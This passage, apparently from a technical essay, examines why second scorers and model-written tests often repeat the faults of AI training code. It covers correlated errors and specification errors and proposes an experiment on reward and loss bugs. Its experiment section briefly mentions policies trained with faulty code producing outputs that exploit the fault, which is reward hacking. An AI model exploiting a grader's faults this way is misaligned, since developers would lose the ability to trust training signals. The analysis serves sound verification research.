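| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
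| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

In the last row, the models still had the method's name and the surrounding code, and they exposed the bugs in more methods than when they could read the buggy code. Adding a description helped little while the code remained visible. Replacing the code with a description worked best, even though a model had written that description from the buggy code.

Models that wrote a larger share of useful tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of misleading tests from buggy code. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may find more bugs, but this pattern is a reason not to assume that greater skill will solve the problem.

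Even the best approach exposed the bugs in only 23% of the methods. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly concluded that model-generated tests do not reliably catch faults in model-written code, and that describing the intended behaviour in words might help only slightly.

Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value. In Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, a set of n tests that tend to catch the same bugs is worth roughly as much as

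n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, 100 tests are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. Ma and colleagues also found that models' programs passed the models' own tests more easily than official ones.

When one model writes both the training code and its check, the check may repeat the code's faults. Take the earlier example of a training grader with a 10% chance of a fault, and suppose that the second scorer's only mistakes are those it shares with the grader. If it repeats 2% of the grader's faults, agreement between the two lowers the chance of a fault to 0.2%. If it repeats half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it repeats 90%, to about 9%. A model that reads the training code before writing the check is likely to repeat more of its faults, so developers should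 give the model the written objective and the format of the saved outputs, but not the training code.

### Where shared errors come from

The table ranks the main sources of shared error by how hard they are to remove. The order is a judgement, since the studies above do not measure the sources separately. Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a common specification contributes.

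| Source | Example | Does recomputation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It weights every text equally, but the developers want to weight every token equally | No |
| Data | A reference solution is wrong | No, although a separate loader removes loading errors |
| Author or model | Both scorers treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers | Partly, if another person or model writes the second scorer without seeing the first |
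| Libraries | Both scorers use the same faulty function to read formulas | Only if the second scorer uses a different library or none |

Recomputing a metric with separate code fully removes only errors in the training code itself. The second scorer can still import the same outside library, so developers also have to check for shared libraries.

Comparing correct implementations of the same specification cannot reveal an error in that specification. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, d(x) is 1 on every input where the specification differs from what the developers want, because every correct implementation gives the same wrong result there.

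If d(x) is below 1, adding versions helps a developer who compares their scores, even where it makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose 60% of developers would score a certain answer wrongly. A majority of three scorers is then wrong 65% of the time. But all three are wrong only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time, so at least one is right about 78% of the time. A person would read the answer if the three disagreed.

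Reference cases can expose a wrong specification, but only if people assign the scores by looking at the outputs. Someone who derives the scores from the written objective will copy its error. A safer method is to have someone who knows what the model is for, but has not read the written objective, rank a few outputs.

### An experiment on training code

The missing evidence is how often a second scorer repeats faults in actual reward and loss code. Researchers could collect 200 such faults, each with the written objective and the faulty code. Some could come from public repositories, but a language model may have seen the correction during its own training, so others should be recent or newly planted. For each fault, the researchers would obtain four second scorers:

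- one by a person who has not seen the training code
- one by the model that wrote the training code, given only the written objective
- one by a model from another company, also given only the written objective
- one by a model that has read the training code

All four would score the same saved outputs, including some from policies trained with the faulty code, because those outputs exploit the fault. People would judge a sample without knowing any of the scores. The main result would be the share of faults that each kind of scorer repeats. This share should be calculated over faults instead of outputs, so that one very common failure does not dominate the average as it did in 1986. If the true share is 20%, 200 faults give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 3 percentage points.

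A fifth group should spend the same number of hours writing reference cases and reading the training code. Knight and Leveson complained that almost no university experiment had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money. Second scorers would be worth the effort in most large runs if they caught 60 faults that this group missed, but if they caught only five, developers would do better to spend the hours on reference cases.
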